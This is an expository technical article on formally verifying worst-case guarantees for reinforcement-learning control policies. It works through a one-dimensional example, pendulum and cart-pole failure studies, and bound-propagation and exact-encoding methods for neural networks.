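# Verifying worst-case performance guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies over all initial states

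## Policies, returns and initial states

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action. The policy makes decisions in sequence, such as how hard to brake a car or which way to steer a drone, and is now usually a neural network. A training algorithm runs the policy repeatedly, scores each decision with a number, and adjusts the policy until the total score is high. Engineers normally judge a policy by running it from many randomly drawn starting situations and averaging the total scores.

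Worst-case verification aims to replace that average with a proof that a trained policy meets a stated requirement from every starting situation in a given set, including those nobody tested. It draws on control theory, which has long studied how to keep machines stable, and on formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct.

### States, actions and returns

The state $s_t$ contains everything about the system at step $t$ that affects what happens next. For a drone, that might be its position, tilt and speed. The policy $\pi$ takes the state and outputs an action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The environment's dynamics $F$ determine the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$. Real dynamics often have a random element, which we leave out here for simplicity. Each step also yields a numerical reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. A trajectory is the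 sequence of states and actions that follows from a starting state $s_0$. The closed loop is the policy and its environment running together, with each action affecting the next state.

The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says the discount factor $\gamma$ serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the trajectory never ends, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to rewards that arrive early. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the policy takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17.

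The value $V_\pi(s_0)$ is the return that the policy obtains from a given starting state, or the expected return if the outcome is random. Value is the relevant quantity here because it is defined separately for each starting state. Control theorists call the environment the plant and the policy the controller, write $x$ and $u$ for state and action, and aim to keep costs low rather than rewards high.

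### A one-dimensional example

Take a state that is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, with dynamics and policy

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t, \qquad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is the most common building block of neural networks. The policy is therefore a neural network with two neurons. The reward is $-x^2$, which penalises distance from zero, and the discount is 0.9. The initial set, the set of starting states the guarantee must cover, is the interval $[-1, 1]$.

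When $x$ is positive the second neuron outputs zero and $u = -x$. When $x$ is negative the first neuron outputs zero, and $u = -x$ again. So the next state is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, and the closed loop halves the state at every step. After $t$ steps the state is $0.5^t x$ and the reward is $-0.25^t x^2$, which makes the value a geometric series:

$$V(x) = -x^2 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (0.9 \times 0.25)^t = -\frac{x^2}{1 - 0.225} = -\frac{x^2}{0.775}.$$

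From $x = 1$ the first three discounted rewards are −1, −0.225 and about −0.051, and the full sum is about −1.29.

Hardly any real policy can be written as a formula this simple. For a network with thousands of neurons, a verification method has to bound the policy's behaviour without such a formula. The toy problem is useful because its exact answers are known, so any such bound can be compared with them to see how loose it is.

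### The average and the worst case

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the mean of the value over a probability distribution $p_0$ of starting states. Murphy defines the optimal policy as the one that makes this mean as large as possible. The worst-case objective is the lowest value anywhere in an initial set $S_0$:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0}\big[V_\pi(s_0)\big], \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{s_0 \in S_0} V_\pi(s_0).$$

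In the example, suppose every start in $[-1, 1]$ is equally likely. The mean of $x^2$ is then 1/3, so the average value is $-\tfrac{1}{3}/0.775$, or about −0.43. The worst value, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, is about −1.29, which is three times the average even though the policy behaves sensibly everywhere.

The gap between the average and worst values can widen without any change to the policy. If the starts are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average value improves to about −0.004. The worst value over $[-1, 1]$ stays at −1.29, because it depends only on which starts are possible, not how often they occur. A policy can therefore have a high average value and still perform very badly from a rare start. Trial runs alone cannot rule out such failures, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

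The two objectives can be combined. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies to maximise the expected discounted return, subject to the constraint that the trajectory from every state in $S_0$ stays among the safe states for the first $K$ steps. A verifier must prove that the constraint holds. In one example, a drone must fly past obstacles to a goal, with $K = 50$. The drone only needs to be fast on average, but from every state in $S_0$ it must avoid every obstacle and keep its tilt within a fixed range for the first 50 steps.

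### The form of a guarantee

A worst-case guarantee has a standard shape: for every state in this set, under this model, this property holds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, put all the verification methods in their survey into that frame. In symbols,

$$\text{for all } s_0 \in S_0: \quad \tau_\pi(s_0) \models \varphi,$$

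where $\tau_\pi(s_0)$ is the trajectory that the policy generates from $s_0$, $\varphi$ is the specification (the exact property to prove), and $\models$ means "satisfies".

Weakening any part of the guarantee makes it easier to prove but less useful. For example, one can shrink the initial set or shorten the horizon, which is the number of steps the guarantee covers. Readers most easily forget that the guarantee also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the dynamics $F$ are a ReLU network and that the verifier has access to it. A proof about $F$ applies to a physical drone only to the extent that the drone behaves like $F$.

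Most specifications are one of four kinds of property or a mixture of them. The most familiar is safety, which means the trajectory never enters an unsafe set. For a robot that must not collide with anything, Marzari and colleagues write this as $s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}$ for all $s_0$ in the initial set and all $t \geq 0$. In the running example, "$|x|$ never exceeds 1" is a safety property, and it is true because the state only shrinks.

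A policy can be safe but useless. For example, a policy that always outputs $u = 0$ is safe because it leaves $x$ where it started. Goal-reaching specifications therefore require the trajectory to enter a target set at some point, often by a deadline. The policy in the running example brings every initial state to within 0.1 of zero in four steps, since $1/16 = 0.0625$. Three steps are too few, because a trajectory starting at $x = 1$ is then still at 0.125.

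A state can reach a target and pass straight through it. Settling, which control theorists call stability, requires the state to approach the target and remain near it. The running policy settles at zero from every initial state.

The remaining kind is a return threshold, $V_\pi(s_0) \geq c$ for every $s_0$ in the initial set. The policy in the running example passes with $c = -1.3$ but fails with $c = -1$, although its average return of −0.43 is well above −1. It earns less than −1 from every start with $|x|$ above about 0.88, which is some 12% of the interval.

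Bad states usually carry bad rewards, but a return above a threshold does not guarantee safety, because discounting shrinks later penalties and many good steps can offset a bad one. For example, a different policy might hold $x$ at zero, let it jump to 1.9 at step ten, and then bring it straight back. The discounted penalty is $0.9^{10} \times 1.9^2$, or about 1.26, so the return is above −1.3 even though the state went far outside $[-1, 1]$. This policy would violate a safety specification that requires the state to stay in that range at every step. Marzari and colleagues list safety, robustness to noise and reachability as the usual targets of verification. They do not include a bound on the return, though return is what the training algorithm optimises.

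Specifications can also be combined, as in "reach-avoid" properties, which require a policy to reach one region while staying out of another. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can express much richer requirements. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. However, they say methods that support richer specifications typically scale worse and need stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy.

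### Proofs, counterexamples and "don't know"

A verifier is a program that takes an initial set, a model, a policy and a specification, and tries to determine whether the guarantee holds. A false guarantee has a counterexample, a starting state from which the specification fails. The starting state $x = 0.9$ is a counterexample to "the return is at least −1", because its value is $-0.81/0.775$, or about −1.05.

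Testing can refute a guarantee by finding one counterexample, but it can't prove the guarantee, because an interval contains infinitely many initial states and any test tries only finitely many. Researchers call the deliberate search for counterexamples falsification. Manganaris and colleagues consider it easier than verification and good at exposing faults, but a search that finds no counterexample doesn't establish a guarantee.

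*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A verifier that is both sound and complete will, given enough time, settle every question a user puts to it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound. Every certificate needs soundness, but soundness concerns the mathematical network that the verifier analyses. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits small numerical differences between that network and the version that runs on a computer to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

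Exact, or complete, methods encode the whole network as a system of constraints and search for a violation. Marzari and colleagues note that the running time of these methods grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Most practical verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation instead, which is a set that contains everything that can occur and possibly some things that cannot.

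In the running example, one step maps $[-1, 1]$ exactly onto $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If a verifier computes the looser interval $[-0.7, 0.7]$ instead, it can still prove that $|x|$ stays within 1 for that step, because the looser interval lies inside $[-1, 1]$. But it cannot confirm that $|x|$ is at most 0.6 after the step, although this is true, because the computed interval includes values such as 0.65 that no trajectory reaches in that step.

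*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such a result a false alarm and the input behind it a spurious counterexample, because the actual network's output on that input satisfies the specification. *FAME* (2026) describes the outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. Over-approximation can keep the verifier from proving a true property, but it never leads it to prove a false one. The usual remedy is to split the input region into smaller pieces and bound each one more tightly, though this may require exponentially many pieces.

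### Single decisions and whole trajectories

The easiest thing to verify about a policy is a single decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier checks that the policy never prefers "forward" for any sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one. This check needs no model of the environment, so verifiers built for ordinary neural networks can perform it without modification. Most tools verify single decisions, and only three of the entries in Marzari and colleagues' comparison of methods analyze more than one step.

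Checks of this kind do not show what happens over a trajectory. Multiplying the running policy's weights by five gives $u = -5x$. Every action still has the right sign, pushing left when the state is to the right of zero and right when it is to the left. A verifier could prove this for the whole interval. But the next state is $x - 2.5x = -1.5x$, so each push overshoots zero by more than the last. From $x = 0.5$ the state goes to −0.75 and then to 1.125, which is outside the safe interval.

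A policy may also choose terribly in some state and still be safe, if the closed loop never visits that state. Safety depends on which states the policy's own earlier actions lead to, and checking one decision can't determine that. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that a policy can be robust at every individual step and still violate safety as small errors compound over a long horizon. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyze the policy and the dynamics together over successive steps, and both the computation required and the slack in its over-approximations tend to grow with the horizon.

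## What an average return leaves out

Checking a policy over many steps takes a lot of computation, but a high average return can't replace that check. It limits how bad the worst case can be, but only weakly for rare initial states and not at all for those with probability zero. Researchers mostly rely on averages. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments used performance evaluation, such as measuring the expected return on a benchmark problem.

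### How far the average limits the worst case

Suppose there are finitely many starting states and start $s$ occurs with probability $p(s)$. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can obtain from $s$. The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ at $s$ is $\delta(s) = V^*(s) - V_\pi(s)$, which is never negative, and its average shortfall is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_s p(s)\,\delta(s).$$

Since no term in the sum is negative, no single term can exceed the total. So $p(s)\,\delta(s) \leq \varepsilon$, and therefore

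$$\delta(s) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{p(s)}.$$

If a task has 1,000 equally likely starts, each with an optimal return of 100, a policy that earns 100 from 999 of them and 0 from the last has a mean return of 99.9. Its average shortfall is 0.1, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.1/0.001 = 100 at any one start, which is the shortfall at the last one. Using this bound to guarantee a return of at least 90 from every start would require a mean of at least 99.99, and an engineer would have to know the mean to that precision.

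When a policy observes the full state, the best action depends only on the current state and not on where the trajectory began, so a single policy can be optimal from every start. Any policy that exactly maximises the average return then has an average shortfall of zero, which means its shortfall is zero at every start that has positive probability. If the starting distribution has full support, meaning that it gives every start some probability, such a policy is optimal from every start and therefore also maximises the worst-case return.

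In practice, training stops at some positive $\varepsilon$, and improving the return from a rare start barely raises the average. A network of limited size may also be unable to represent a policy that is optimal everywhere, so that raising the return from some starts lowers it from others. Suppose a network can represent only the policy above, with a mean return of 99.9 and a worst return of 0, and another that earns 99 from every start. However long training continues, maximizing the average selects the first policy, which fails completely from one start.

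With a continuous range of starts, each start has probability zero, so the bound does not limit the shortfall there. For a region with probability $p$, the bound limits only the average shortfall within the region, to $\varepsilon/p$. In the running example, a policy could match the original except between $x = 0.999$ and $x = 1$, where it loses 100 in return. Trajectories that start elsewhere never enter this interval, because the state halves at every step. The interval has probability 0.0005, so the average return drops by only 0.05, from −0.43 to −0.48.

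The average also leaves out any start that the test distribution never produces. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, first from the standard starts and then from states that a robot had reached partway through a task. The tasks and success criterion were the same in both tests. All six policies succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from the standard starts, but the highest success rate from the mid-task states was 64.40%. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 96.83% to 54.00%.

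### Similar averages on the pendulum

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, compared average returns with the worst they could find on two standard control problems. In the simpler one, a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Let $\theta$ be the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque. With the default constants, the angular acceleration is $3u + 15\sin\theta$. The simulator limits $u$ to between −2 and 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 while gravity contributes up to 15. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The reward at each step is

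$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2),$$

with $\theta$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The best possible reward is zero, for standing upright at rest. A normal episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds.

Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then fitted simpler controllers to imitate it, using states recorded during training. One was a network with a single layer of 10 neurons. The others were symbolic controllers, short algebraic formulas that a person can read. Imitation alone produced a formula with a mean return of only −1,061, so they tuned the formulas' constants to raise the average, using either gradients or CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published.

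They also used CMA-ES to search for bad starting states. It samples a set of starting states, keeps those with the lowest returns, and samples the next set closer to them. The search may miss the true worst start, so the lowest return it finds shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

| Controller | Mean return, 200 steps | Worst return found, 1,000 steps | Mean return after changing the integration scheme, 200 steps |
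|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −426.4 | −138 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −873.8 | −703 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −926.8 | −304 |
| Symbolic, tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −9,869.6 (shared entry) | −659 |
| Symbolic, tuned by gradients | −207 | −9,869.6 (shared entry) | −604 |

The searches for bad starts used episodes of 1,000 steps, five times as long as the episodes used to compute the mean returns. The extra length has little effect on the return of a policy that gets the pendulum upright, since it loses almost nothing afterwards, but a policy that fails keeps losing reward until the episode ends. Even so, the deep network and the Landajuela formula have nearly identical means, and the worst return found for the formula is about twice as bad as the worst found for the network.

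A short calculation explains the −9,869.6. The formula tuned by gradients is

$$u = \frac{(1.30\,\omega + 4.18\sin\theta)\cos\theta + 0.36\sin\theta}{-0.52}.$$

When the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, $\theta = \pi$ and $\omega = 0$. Every term in the numerator contains either $\omega$ or $\sin\theta$, so the torque is zero. Gravity contributes $15\sin\pi$, which is also zero, so the pendulum never moves. The penalty is $\pi^2$ per step, or about 9.87, and totals 9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which matches the search result to the last printed digit. Over a normal episode the return would be about −1,974, against a mean of −207. The formula tuned by CMA-ES has the same structure, so it also gives zero torque here. Cyranka and colleagues print one search result for the two formulas without saying which one produced it, but the calculation applies to both.

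Random trials would almost never reveal this failure. Near the bottom, both formulas push the pendulum in the direction it is already moving, so even a tiny swing grows until the pendulum escapes. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the formula tuned by CMA-ES has a return of about −1,409, far below its mean of −165, from a start that matches hanging at rest to five decimal places. The pendulum was upright and nearly still after 10.85 seconds, but few random starts would be close enough to the bottom to lose so much time.

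Other failures cover a whole patch of starts. For a shorter formula,

$$u = -\frac{2.865\,\omega\cos\theta + 6.973\sin\theta}{1.048},$$

Cyranka and colleagues proved returns of about −7,483 over 1,000 steps from four separate starts. In each, the pendulum begins about 156 degrees from upright and moves slowly. The likely reason for the low returns is that $\sin\theta$ is about 0.4 at this angle, so gravity contributes about 6 to the angular acceleration, which is the most the motor can cancel. The formula gives a torque of about 2.7, the simulator cuts this to 2, and the pendulum stays to one side of the bottom. The penalty at that angle is about 7.46 per step, close to the proved average of 7.48. Small swings around this angle don't bring the formula's torque below 2, so the pendulum gets stuck from nearby starts too.

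### Proofs that a trajectory never settles

A simulated failure might be an artefact of rounding, especially after 1,000 steps. Cyranka and colleagues therefore reran their simulations with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the true value. The intervals widen as the steps accumulate, and one 1,000-step proof needed 163 bits of precision, about three times what ordinary computer arithmetic provides.

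That method covers a fixed number of steps. To prove that a pendulum never settles, they looked for a periodic orbit, a sequence of states that repeats forever. The vector $x$ contains the $m$ states of a candidate orbit. $G(x)$ contains the differences between each state and the simulator's output from the previous state, including the step from the last state back to the first. A full turn of the pendulum counts as a return to the same angle. The orbit is genuine exactly when $G(x) = 0$.

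Ordinary computation gives a candidate $\bar{x}$ for which $G(\bar{x})$ is tiny but not exactly zero. The proof then studies the map

$$T(x) = x - A\,G(x),$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix that approximates the inverse of $G$'s derivative. This map leaves $x$ unchanged exactly when $G(x) = 0$. Interval arithmetic supplies a bound $Y$ on how far $T$ moves $\bar{x}$. It also supplies a factor $q$ such that, within a distance $r^*$ of $\bar{x}$, applying $T$ to two points multiplies the distance between them by at most $q$. If $q$ is below 1, applying $T$ repeatedly moves the candidate by at most

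$$Y + qY + q^2Y + \dots = \frac{Y}{1-q}.$$

If this total is no more than $r^*$, the sequence stays in the region where the bounds hold and converges to a genuine orbit.

Cyranka and colleagues proved that the formula tuned by gradients has periodic orbits in the simulator used for training. In one of them, the pendulum keeps rotating past the upright position and repeats its motion every 38 steps. The reward on this orbit never rises above about −0.18, so the undiscounted return falls without limit. They describe the orbits they proved as stable, meaning that trajectories starting nearby stay nearby. Their search found no stable periodic orbits for the deep network on the pendulum.

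### A change of integration scheme

A simulator approximates continuous physics in discrete steps, and different schemes can approximate the same equation of motion. The explicit Euler scheme updates the pendulum's angle using the old velocity. The semi-implicit scheme, which Cyranka and colleagues used for training, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle.

Switching from semi-implicit to explicit Euler, with the time step still at 0.05 seconds, lowered the Landajuela formula's mean return from −150 to −703 and the worst return found over 1,000 steps from −873.8 to −5,391.1. The deep network's mean return changed only slightly, from −149 to −138.

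For the Landajuela formula, Cyranka and colleagues proved that periodic orbits exist under both schemes at steps of 0.01 seconds and shorter, where both follow the continuous motion more closely. At a step of 0.001 seconds, the orbits repeat after 1.84 seconds in one scheme and 1.87 in the other. The orbit therefore probably belongs to the pendulum itself under this controller, and the coarse training simulator happened not to reproduce it.

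### A cart that leaves its track

The other problem is the cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart moves along a track to swing a pole upright and balance it. The reward at each step is $\cos\theta$, so an upright pole earns 1. An episode normally lasts 500 steps but ends early if the cart goes too far. In the training simulator, which used explicit Euler integration for this problem, the deep network had an average return of 382.9, compared with 334.3 for a symbolic formula and 332.9 for a network with 25 neurons.

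Searching only for low rewards would miss a controller that balances the pole while the cart speeds away. Cyranka and colleagues so searched for starts with a high penalty, defined as half the sum of the squared cart velocity and squared pole angular velocity, minus the reward. They ran 2,000 steps with early termination switched off. In the training simulator, the worst penalties they found were about 29,878 for the formula and 521 for the small network. The deep network's worst penalty was −226.5, which is negative because the pole stood upright for most of the run.

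Under the semi-implicit scheme, one of the formula's bad trajectories keeps the pole within about 0.01 radians of upright while the cart speeds up and leaves the track. With the early-ending rule switched off, the reward at each step is close to the maximum. The trajectory could therefore meet a return threshold, but it would violate a safety specification on the cart's position.

Cyranka and colleagues proved penalties of about 26,700 for the formula under explicit Euler and 37,900 under the semi-implicit scheme. (The figures in their theorem are ten times as large, but the detailed results and the search both match the smaller ones.) They could not prove penalties for the deep network, because the intervals grew too wide as they passed repeatedly through layers of 400 and 300 neurons. They did prove that the network has periodic orbits, which are a harmless wobble of at most 0.06 radians.

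They concluded that larger networks are more robust than small networks and formulas. Their results suggest this, but they tested only two simple problems, with one deep network each. When they halved the time step and used the semi-implicit scheme, the deep network averaged 760.9 with a standard deviation of only 18.4, but the search still found an initial state with a penalty of about 396,000.

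### Searching for bad starts

An engineer can avoid such surprises by testing a fine grid of starts if nearby starts lead to similar trajectories. In the running example, the gap between two trajectories halves at every step, so a test at $x = 0.5$ is informative about $x = 0.51$.

Many trained policies do not behave like this. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a trained policy on a simulated walker and changed the starting angle of its torso by at most 0.0005 degrees. The trajectories diverged significantly after 50 steps, and the total rewards varied widely. They also estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run rate at which the gap between neighbouring trajectories grows. If two trajectories start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

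$$d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

For the running policy, the exponent λ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so trajectories converge. Young and Pugeault found positive exponents for all three training algorithms they tested on the walker and on a running robot. On problems like these, a grid of successful tests gives little information about performance between the grid points.

Targeted search does much better than random trials at finding failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 300,000 random test episodes, as many as in training, would have less than a 95% chance of including at least one fall.

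Because the final agent fell so rarely, Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier versions, which had fallen more often during training, to train a network to predict the probability of failure from each start. Their search then sampled many possible starts, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. This took a median of 33 episodes across five agents. On a simulated driving task, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. All the starts came from the environment's usual distribution, so ordinary use could eventually produce the same failures. The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one, and could miss failures that appear only late in training.

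The same approach works on the layout of an environment, which can be treated as part of the starting state. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues took agents that navigated 3D mazes at human level on average and searched for layouts where those agents failed to find the goal. Some of these layouts were surprisingly simple. Other agents, including ones with very different network architectures, also failed on the layouts the search found, so training another agent isn't a reliable fix.

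*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes three more ways to search for states that violate the specification. One follows the gradient of a loss that measures how badly a state violates it. Another trains a generator network to produce violating states. The third, particle swarm optimisation, moves a group of candidate states without using gradients, which helps when gradients vanish or explode. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds the failures found by search to a ship-steering policy's training scenarios.

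Even a good search can miss failures that a verifier finds. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran gradient-based search and a complete verifier on the same collision checks for a set of robot policies. The verifier found violations in 2,126 checks, while the search found them in only 1,421, missing about a third.

### Equal scores, unequal safety

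The same experiments show that a high success rate can be a poor measure of safety. Amir and colleagues trained policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map, using distance sensors to avoid obstacles. They kept 780 policies, 260 from each of three training algorithms. All had success rates of at least 96% during training, so there was little reason to prefer one over another on that measure.

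They then checked six properties of each policy. Three covered collisions in which the robot drives forward into an obstacle when it could have turned away, and the other three covered loops in which it turns on the spot forever. Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision check, and only two passed all six checks. Both were trained with PPO, one of the three algorithms. One was much more cautious than the other and needed twice as much distance to an obstacle before it would drive forward.

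These counts don't measure how often the robots would crash. A collision check fails if even one combination of sensor readings in the stated range leads to the wrong action, and the robot might rarely or never meet that combination. But Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on a physical robot, so violations can occur in practice.

Random trials can also fail to show which policies are more reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent, saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the versions had no recorded falls, which left no basis for choosing among them. When the researchers used the failure predictor to guide the tests, they identified a policy more than three times as reliable.

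Such gaps can arise even when the reward covers everything safety requires. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested this in CartPole, where a policy must keep a pole balanced on a cart and the cart within bounds, and the reward covers both requirements. The policies were decision trees, which choose an action by comparing state variables with fixed thresholds. None of the trees with near-maximal average return passed verification for the full 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only step 27.

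The pole might not fall at step 28. König and colleagues' verifier over-approximates the reachable states, so some of its "unsafe" verdicts may be false alarms, and the average return does not distinguish these from real failures.

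## Bounding a neural policy's action over a region of states

To follow trajectories from every state in a set, a verifier must first find which actions the policy could take there. It usually starts from a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. It then computes a range guaranteed to contain every action the network can produce inside the box. Methods differ in how tight this range is and how long it takes to compute. The policy in the running example, $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, is small enough to try each method by hand.

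### Interval propagation

The fastest method propagates the box through the network one layer at a time, computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit, and largest the other way round. The neuron then applies the ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier only has to apply it to the sum's two limits. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

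In the running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie in $[0, 1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. This happens to be the exact range of $u$, but it doesn't show which action the policy takes in each state. Interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent, so it allows both to output 1 at once, although at least one of them is zero in every state. If the policy added the two outputs instead of subtracting one from the other, it would compute $|x|$, which is at most 1, but interval propagation would give an upper bound of 2.

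Suppose the specification requires the action $u$ to satisfy $|u + x| \leq 0.6$. The policy meets this requirement because $u + x$ is always zero, but interval bounds only place $u + x$ in $[-2, 2]$, which is too wide to prove the specification. In a deep network, the overestimation at each layer also widens the ranges in the next.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter approach bounds the action by linear functions of the state instead of by constants. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. Take a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $h$. If $l \geq 0$ the ReLU simply outputs $z$, and if $h \leq 0$ it outputs zero, so in both cases it is already linear. If $l < 0 < h$, the verifier encloses it between two lines:

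$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{h}{h-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it below the ReLU.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive weights and the lower line for those with negative weights. The result is a linear function of the last layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution through the earlier layers leaves a linear function of the state. Over a box of states, this function reaches its maximum at a corner, which can be found from the signs of the coefficients.

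In the running example both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the lines are

$$\frac{x}{2} \leq \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \leq \frac{x}{2} + \frac12, \qquad -\frac{x}{2} \leq \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \leq -\frac{x}{2} + \frac12.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has weight −1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has weight 1, substituting gives

$$-x - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; u \;\leq\; -x + \tfrac12.$$

So $u + x$ is at most 1/2 in size, which proves the specification that intervals could not. The linear bounds also keep the dependence of $u$ on $x$ when the verifier computes the next state, $x + 0.5u$, which narrows its range from $[-1.5, 1.5]$ with intervals to $[-0.75, 0.75]$.

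The best choice of lines depends on the specification. The upper line reaches 1.5 at $x = -1$, so it is too loose to show that $u \leq 1$, which interval bounds did show. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives $u \leq -x/2 + 1/2$, which never exceeds 1 but allows $u + x$ to reach 1. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, α,β-CROWN can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to suit each property.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient of the network. The verifier also needs the limits $l$ and $h$ for each neuron, and running the same procedure with that neuron as the output gives the tightest ones. Besides ReLUs, the method can handle sines and products, which often appear in the dynamics, using similar lines given by Li and colleagues. Its weakness is that every neuron whose input can have either sign loosens the bounds, and a large box produces many such neurons.

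### Exact encodings

An exact method keeps both pieces of each ReLU. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, a mixed-integer encoding adds a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq h\,a, \qquad y \leq z - l\,(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$ these constraints force $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. The verifier adds the limits of the box and the negation of the specification, then uses a solver to find values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the specification holds throughout the box. The encoding is exact because $a$ must be either 0 or 1. If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow values of $y$ up to the upper line of the linear relaxation.

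Satisfiability solvers use a logical version of the same encoding, in which either $z \geq 0$ and $y = z$, or $z \leq 0$ and $y = 0$. NeuralSAT, for example, records why a combination of cases led to a contradiction and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

For the running policy, a solver looking for a state with $u + x > 0.6$ must check four on/off combinations of the two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If exactly one is on, then $u = -x$, so $u + x = 0$. They can both be on or both be off only at $x = 0$, where $u + x$ is also 0. No counterexample exists, and the same argument would prove any tighter limit.

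A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Li and colleagues add that these solvers make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), and that mixed-integer encodings suit only fairly shallow networks made of linear pieces.

### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

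A better solver is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-hard, a result that Marzari and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of test networks that illustrate why. Each network encodes a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

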